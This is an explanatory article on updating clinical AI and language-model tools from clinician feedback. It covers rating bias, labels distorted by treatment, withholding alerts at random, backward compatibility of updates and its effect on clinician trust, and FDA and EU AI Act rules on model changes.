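Ratings and corrections add a further bias, because clinicians choose whether to send them. Suppose a language model produces 1,000 comments, of which 100 are wrong, and clinicians notice 40 of the errors. If they rate 30% of the errors they notice and 5% of all other comments, developers receive 12 negative ratings and 48 positive ones, so 20% of ratings are negative. If they rate only 5% of the errors they notice, developers receive 2 negative ratings and 48 positive ones, so 4% are negative. The model's error rate is 10% in both cases, so a fall in negative ratings may mean only that clinicians are reporting fewer of the errors they notice.

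Developers make the problem worse if they count silence as approval. In the first case, they would label 988 comments as right, including 88 of the 100 errors. Clinicians may have stayed silent because they agreed, did not read the comment, or were busy. A barely edited draft is just as ambiguous, as Poursoltan and colleagues point out, but the time a clinician spends on it gives a clue. A clinician who sends a long letter unchanged after two seconds has not checked it.

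Clinicians who rate comments may also differ from those who don't. A doctor who rates 200 comments has as much influence as 20 colleagues who rate ten each, and the model will move towards her preferences. Developers can limit this by giving each clinician the same total weight, but they still won't hear from people who never rate anything or have stopped using the tool.

When the software and the radiologist both miss a nodule, the radiologist gives no rating or correction, so feedback will teach the model more about its false alarms than about the disease it misses.

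### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy deals with every problem. The table compares four.

| Remedy | Corrects for the effects of treatment? | Corrects mistaken labels? | Avoids selective feedback? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the clinician's judgement first | No | Partly | Yes, if cases are random | Clinicians' time |
| Independent review of a random sample | No | Yes | Yes | Reviewers' time |
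| Withholding output at random | Yes | Partly | No | Some patients lose the benefit |
| Modelling the effect of treatment | Yes, if its assumptions hold | No | No | Detailed data on who gets treated and why |

Adam and colleagues propose that, for a random fraction of patients, clinicians give their opinion just before and just after seeing the model's prediction. Developers can then see how far the prediction changed clinicians' minds and leave unreliable cases out of the update. If a department with 2,000 cases a month did this for 5% of them, at one extra minute per case, it would take 100 minutes a month. The clinician's first opinion can still be wrong, but it can't be copied from the prediction.

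Independent reviewers who see neither the model's output nor the clinician's decision can correct labels such as the 45 false bleeds. If two reviewers each spend five minutes on each of 500 scans, the review takes about 83 hours of reviewer time. They can't correct for the effect of treatment, because a chart doesn't show whether a treated patient would have deteriorated without treatment.

**Dropping affected patients.** Developers can also remove some patients before retraining, which takes little effort but creates a new bias. Colacci and colleagues found that dropping patients who had an alert but no bad outcome may help. In the opening example, that would remove the 30 patients whom treatment saved, but also the 40 who would have stayed well anyway. All 30 flagged patients left in the data deteriorated, so the model would learn that such patients have a 100% risk. Dropping all 100 flagged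 patients avoids this error but leaves the model few high-risk patients to learn from. A similar rule worked best in Adam's simulation.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Those patients may be unusual, since a doctor who offered ECMO against the rule probably chose someone who looked stronger than the model predicted.

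**Modelling the effect of treatment.** A model can predict each patient's risk with and without treatment. For the patients in the opening example, it would predict 30% with treatment and 60% without, and the hospital could base the alert on the risk without treatment or on the difference between the two.

Adding treatment to the model as another variable isn't enough, because doctors treat the sickest patients. Suppose 100 very sick patients have an 80% risk of deteriorating, which treatment halves, and 100 healthier patients have a 20% risk and get no treatment. The records show that 40% of treated patients deteriorated, compared with 20% of untreated patients, so treatment appears to double the risk. Developers can correct for this only if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choices, but a doctor's impression that a patient "looks bad" often isn't recorded. Developers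 also need data on some similar patients who weren't treated.

Ansari and colleagues use the same reasoning to correct a model's measured accuracy. Their formula for precision amounts to

true precision = observed precision + (deteriorations the alerts prevented / patients flagged)

In the example, this gives 30% + 30/100, or 60%. The 30 is hard to estimate because the hospital needs to know how much the treatment lowers risk and how many more patients received it because of the alerts. The correction worked well in simulations, but it covers only models that make one prediction per patient, so it would not suit a deterioration alert that recalculates risk throughout the day.

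### When is it ethical to withhold the output?

A hospital can measure directly what happens without alerts by withholding them for randomly chosen patients. This harms the most patients when the alerts work well, which is also when the ordinary records are most misleading. Suppose the alert in the example flags 1,000 patients a year and the hospital withholds 10% of the alerts. About 60 of those 100 patients will deteriorate, 30 more than if the alerts had been sent. The hospital will learn that the alert's precision is about 60%, with a 95% interval of 50% to 69%. If treatment prevented only 10% of deteriorations, withholding the alerts would lead to six extra deteriorations a year instead of 30.

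Withholding alerts is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether they help. Patients without alerts still get ordinary care, and the alerts might do harm, for example by drawing nurses away from other patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial at this stage, in which some caregivers get the model and others don't. This tests whether patients benefit, which matters more than whether the model stays accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a trial like this can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

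A hospital can also fairly withhold alerts at random when it can't respond to all of them. If a team can visit only 50 of 100 patients with similar risks, choosing the 50 at random harms nobody who would otherwise have had a visit.

Once a trial has shown that the alerts save lives, routinely withholding them is much harder to defend. Ansari and colleagues warn that when a tool has become standard care, patients without its output may be at risk or unfairly receive fewer resources. A hospital could then randomise only patients whose risk is close to the alert threshold. If the threshold is set properly, the expected harm of a missed case there equals that of a false alarm, so the hospital loses little by deciding at random. *AI as an intervention* mentions safe micro-randomisation, which means randomising individual decisions within safe limits, as a strategy that researchers may need to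 develop. But researchers can learn little about the highest-risk patients from those near the threshold.

A hospital may be able to avoid withholding altogether. Poursoltan and colleagues list three alternatives: comparing units that adopt a tool at different times, comparing outcomes after a tool is introduced with a forecast based on earlier trends, and comparing patients just above the threshold with those just below it. All three rely on assumptions that a randomised comparison would not need, for example that nothing else changed when a unit adopted the tool.

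Patients without alerts are also a poor comparison group if their clinicians have learned from alerts about other patients. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* tested for this with alerts about medicines for patients with acute kidney injury. The alerts' effect did not detectably change with how long they had been active at a hospital or how many a clinician had already seen. At Penda, by contrast, clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts over time, possibly because they had learned from earlier ones.

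A hospital that withholds output should get approval from an ethics committee and decide in advance what results would end the experiment. It also needs a rule for emergencies. In Penda's comparison group, a young adult died after the tool had produced several red alerts that nobody could see. A hospital could show clinicians every alert above a very high risk threshold, whichever group the patient is in, but then it couldn't use patients without visible alerts to measure the model's accuracy above that threshold.

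## What do model updates do to trust, and who may make them?

Even if developers avoid corrupted data and produce a more accurate model, clinicians may make more mistakes with it, because the new version can be wrong in cases where they had learned to rely on the old one.

Suppose version 1 of a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and version 2 is right in 85. Version 2 corrects 13 of version 1's 20 errors but fails on 8 cases that version 1 got right. Backward compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one keeps. Here it is 72 of 80, or 90%.

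Suppose a clinician has learned exactly which 20 cases version 1 gets wrong. She decides those herself, getting three in four right, and follows version 1 on the other 80. The table compares her with a colleague who follows all the advice.

| Correct decisions per 100 cases | Version 1 | Version 2, same habits | Version 2, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician who knows where the system fails | 95 | 87 | about 96 |
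| Clinician who follows everything | 80 | 85 | 85 |

The update helps the colleague immediately but at first harms the clinician whose trust was well calibrated. She makes 8 more mistakes per 100 cases until she learns the new pattern, and then about one fewer than before. If relearning took her 100 cases, she would need about 640 more to make up for the extra mistakes. Relearning could easily take longer, because if she finds out the truth in only one case in five, she will discover one of the new errors about every 60 cases.

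If version 2 had been fully compatible, correcting five old errors and adding none, she would have stayed at 95 with her old habits.

### How much accuracy does compatibility cost?

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this effect with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. In the study's game, an AI system advised workers on whether an object was defective. They could accept the advice, or pay for a perfect answer and earn nothing. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. The system was initially 80% accurate, so a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average. To earn money, workers had to learn where the system failed, for example on blue squares.

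After 75 of the 150 objects, the system's accuracy rose to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, which left errors only on some of the objects the system had already got wrong, such as small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on new kinds of object. The compatible update raised workers' earnings. Workers who got the incompatible update did worse than those who kept the old, less accurate system.

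The size of this loss doesn't carry over to medicine. Bansal and colleagues made the correct labels random, so the workers had no expertise to help them spot a bad recommendation. Clinicians can sometimes recognise implausible advice, which would protect them from some new errors. But the workers received feedback on every object, and the errors followed a simple rule, so they could relearn more easily than most clinicians could.

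Bansal and colleagues also retrained models for three real prediction tasks, using 5,000 examples instead of 200, and report compatibility scores from 40% to 76%. The lowest score is hard to reconcile with their definition. If the old model was right in 80% of cases, a new one that kept only 40% of those correct answers could be right in at most 52%, yet they report that the new model ranked patients better than the old one. They describe a score of zero as meaning that all the new model's errors are new, so the scores may instead be the share of its errors that the old model also made. In the earlier example, that share is 7 of 15, or 47%.

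Developers can make an update more compatible by training it with a larger penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but very high compatibility reduced it more.

Ötleş, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, adapted the idea to models that rank patients by risk. They take pairs of patients in which only one had the outcome, keep the pairs the old model ranked correctly, and measure the share of those that the new model also ranks correctly. Unlike the simpler measure, this one doesn't depend on an alert threshold, so it suits a doctor who works down a list.

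In one experiment, models predicted deaths in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The old model was trained on 1,000 patients and the update on 5,000. Ordinary updates had a compatibility of 94.7%. Also training the updates for compatibility raised this to 96.6%, a gain of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 3.5). The AUC fell by 0.009, with an interval from a fall of 0.030 to a rise of 0.011.

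If the old model's AUC was 0.80, these averages mean that the compatible update made about 15 fewer new ranking errors per 1,000 pairs but corrected about 24 fewer old ones. The net loss of nine correctly ranked pairs could be due to chance. Of 121 combinations of settings, 57 significantly improved compatibility without significantly reducing AUC, though they may have reduced it by an amount too small to detect. Ötleş and colleagues did not test the updates with users, and they say it is unclear what counts as a good compatibility score.

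Compatibility also counts all the old version's right answers equally, but new errors do the most harm where clinicians follow advice without checking it. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the update to each user, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 13% on average, with wide variation. Two doctors on the same ward could then get different advice about the same patient. An update can also leave a model's answer unchanged but alter the reasons it displays, which *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) treats as a separate kind of compatibility.

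### An update that moves some patients off the list

A model update can improve average accuracy while largely dropping one group of patients from the alerts. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated updates with records from 78,475 emergency department visits. One update used the same information as the old model, and the other added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had within three hours of arrival. The table shows the results when each model listed the 20% of patients most likely to need admission.

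| | Retrained on the old inputs | With laboratory results | With laboratory results and separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all admitted patients on the list | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Share of admitted patients without results on the list | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Share of listed patients who were admitted | 80.2% | 85.8% | 85.0% |

The model had learned that untested patients are probably at lower risk, which is correct on average, and its probabilities for them became better calibrated. But a doctor who used the list to find sick patients not yet tested would no longer find most of them, and nothing on the screen would explain why.

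She would have lost little skilled help, since a random list of the same length would have caught 20% of these patients. Even so, who gets attention changes a lot. At a second hospital, the share fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

Training for compatibility, which Ötleş and colleagues suggest, restored the share only to 11.3% and lowered the AUC by about 0.012. Setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results worked much better. This approach keeps the update's scores and reserves the same share of alerts for untested patients as they had under ordinary retraining. Black patients without results still did slightly worse than before (11.7%, down from 14.2%), so a hospital also has to check groups within the untested patients.

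None of these studies tested clinicians, and there seem to be no experiments that follow clinicians through a real update. A hospital could run one by giving a new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians first, then comparing how often each group accepts wrong advice on the kinds of case where the new version introduced errors.

### When a vendor replaces the language model

A vendor can replace the language model behind a tool without changing anything on the clinician's screen. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that updates to an AI service can disrupt other companies' applications that depend on it. Nilsen and colleagues cite vendor updates as one reason hospitals can't treat such tools as stable products.

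Penda's AI Consult, for example, uses GPT-4o. If Penda switched to another model, the traffic light would look the same, but the physicians' finding that about 92% of red alerts were sound would apply only to GPT-4o. Penda also refined its prompt while using GPT-4o, and the same prompt might produce more or fewer red alerts with a different model.

Some of a clinician's experience with AI Consult would still apply after a model update. The tool's advice would still be based only on what she had typed, so she would have reason to discount advice that ignored something missing from the notes. But if she had learned that the tool was weak on children's doses, she would have to test whether that was still true.

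Measuring compatibility is harder for a language model because it may answer the same question differently each time. A hospital could run the old model twice on 1,000 stored sets of notes, then run the new one. If the old model gives the same colour both times in 93% of cases and the new one matches it in 91%, the update has changed little. If the new one matches it in only 75%, physicians should review a sample of the differences before clinicians see the new advice.

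### When to repeat training or a silent trial

When a maker announces that accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, clinicians can't tell from that whether they need to change their habits. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this kind of problem update opacity, meaning that users can't tell how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. It also warns that hospitals often lack the correct answers they would need to measure compatibility.

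Comparing the two versions on the same patients reduces that work. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one version is right whenever they disagree, so reviewers can count the new errors by checking only the disagreements. In the opening example, they would check 21 of every 100 cases. With 450 cases, they would check about 95 and could estimate the rate of new errors as 8%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. As with any silent trial, a rare disease would require many more patients.

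The hospital's response should depend on what changed. These rules are a reasonable starting point:

| Change | What to tell or teach clinicians | New silent trial? |
|---|---|---|
| New alert threshold or recalibrated probabilities | What an alert or a stated risk now means | Usually not, if a replay on recent patients gives the expected results |
| Retraining with the same inputs | The new errors, with practice cases if they cluster in one group | A short one, with both versions running |
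| A new source of data | How advice changes for patients with and without the data | Yes |
| A different language model | The tool's strengths and limits, from the beginning | Yes |
| A new use or group of patients | Full onboarding for that use | Yes |

Even a simple recalibration needs an announcement, because some clinicians may have learned to correct the old probabilities in their heads.

Bansal and colleagues point out that vendors may update a model too often for experts to retrain each time, and that developers often can't summarise the changes in terms people understand. A hospital could ask for fewer, larger updates so that clinicians have time to learn each version. It should not delay fixing a dangerous fault to achieve this, but it can warn clinicians about the fault and the fix together.

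### Who may change a model in the United States?

A hospital can't always choose when or how to update its system, because medical device law restricts what the maker may change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This suits a locked model, but a maker that wants to make a significant change generally has to apply to the FDA again.

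Since a change in the law in December 2022, a maker can avoid repeated applications by getting a predetermined change control plan authorised in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the plan three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol covers data management, retraining, testing and release. It includes the results that a new version has to achieve.
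- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The FDA published this final guidance in December 2024, and its August 2025 reissue recommends the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, so makers may meet the law's requirements in another way. It covers changes that software makes automatically and changes that involve human decisions. Its examples include software for patient monitoring, skin lesions, ventilator settings and X-rays that show the position of a feeding tube.

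Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has already been updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The maker also had to show that the new version performed no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients, and to ensure that no patient's data was used for both training and testing.

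These requirements would reveal a fall in accuracy for one subgroup, but not necessarily a change in which of its cases the model gets wrong. If the old and new versions each detect 80 of 100 cases in a subgroup, the new one could still miss 15 that the old one found. Adding a limit on new errors to the modification protocol would address this.

Most makers of AI devices don't use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Dabek and colleagues studied devices from 2023 to 2025 and called the low use a missed opportunity. Makers may avoid the plans partly because they have to specify changes and tests before they have much experience with the product in use.

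A plan also doesn't cover changes too small to need an FDA application, though clinicians might notice some of them. The maker normally just documents these changes in its own records. The law excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, so the guidance doesn't apply to it.

### What does the European Union's AI Act require?

The AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI, including systems that need an outside assessment as medical devices. Three of its articles directly concern trust and updates.

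Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since even physicians trained in AI showed this bias in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. A hospital would have better evidence that oversight works if it measured how often clinicians accepted wrong advice.

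Article 15 requires the makers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This fits the earlier example of radiologists accepting false bleeds that then become training labels. The rule less clearly covers a correct alert that prevents a deterioration and so makes the patient's record misleading, because the alert was not biased. Yearly retraining can damage a locked model in the same way, although the model doesn't learn continuously.

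Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check a product has to pass before sale, after any "substantial modification". Changes to a learning system are exempt if the maker defined them during the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description has to be. "Substantial modification" also doesn't correspond directly to any concept in the EU's medical device regulation, so a maker could satisfy the AI Act and still be unsure how device law will treat the same update.

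Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, those duties now begin on 2 August 2028. Device law applies in the meantime.

### Can a model learn from one hospital's feedback?

Both the American and European rules allow this if the maker plans the changes and tests in advance. A plan could plausibly allow a model's probabilities to be adjusted within fixed limits using data from each hospital. Letting a model learn from whatever clinicians click would be much harder to justify. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorised American plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

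Testing may be a bigger obstacle than permission. The FDA guidance recommends that test data generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. This suits a product sold everywhere, but a model adapted to one hospital must be tested on that hospital's patients. If 100 hospitals each had their own version, the maker would need 100 local tests, and each could require thousands of patients if the condition is uncommon. Clinicians would also benefit less from pooled audits, because colleagues elsewhere would be using a different model.

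*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) proposes a way to limit the risk of updating a model from clinicians' feedback. A separate monitor, which does not learn from that feedback, would accept or reject each update and could restore the previous version. Developers would calibrate the monitor on data not used in the update and report how often it restores an old version. If it never does, either every update was good or the monitor doesn't work. Someone would still have to check patient outcomes, because clinicians' corrections can be wrong.

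### What must clinicians be told?

US law lets the FDA require instructions for using a device safely as it changes under its predetermined change control plan, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the reissued guidance also covers labelling. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper on principles for these plans, argues that users need to know a device's performance and intended use before and after a change. It also describes the public summary the FDA recommends, which includes the planned changes, tests, performance requirements and how the maker will inform users.

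Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe its accuracy and any changes the maker has planned.

Neither set of rules clearly requires a maker to tell clinicians which cases the new version gets wrong that the old one got right. A maker could meet a general duty to describe performance by reporting that accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. The clinician in the opening example would find it more useful to know that version 2 corrects 13 old errors per 100 cases but adds 8 new ones, mostly in children. A hospital can ask for this information in its contract, along with advance notice of each update and the right to run both versions side by side until it has finished its own comparison.
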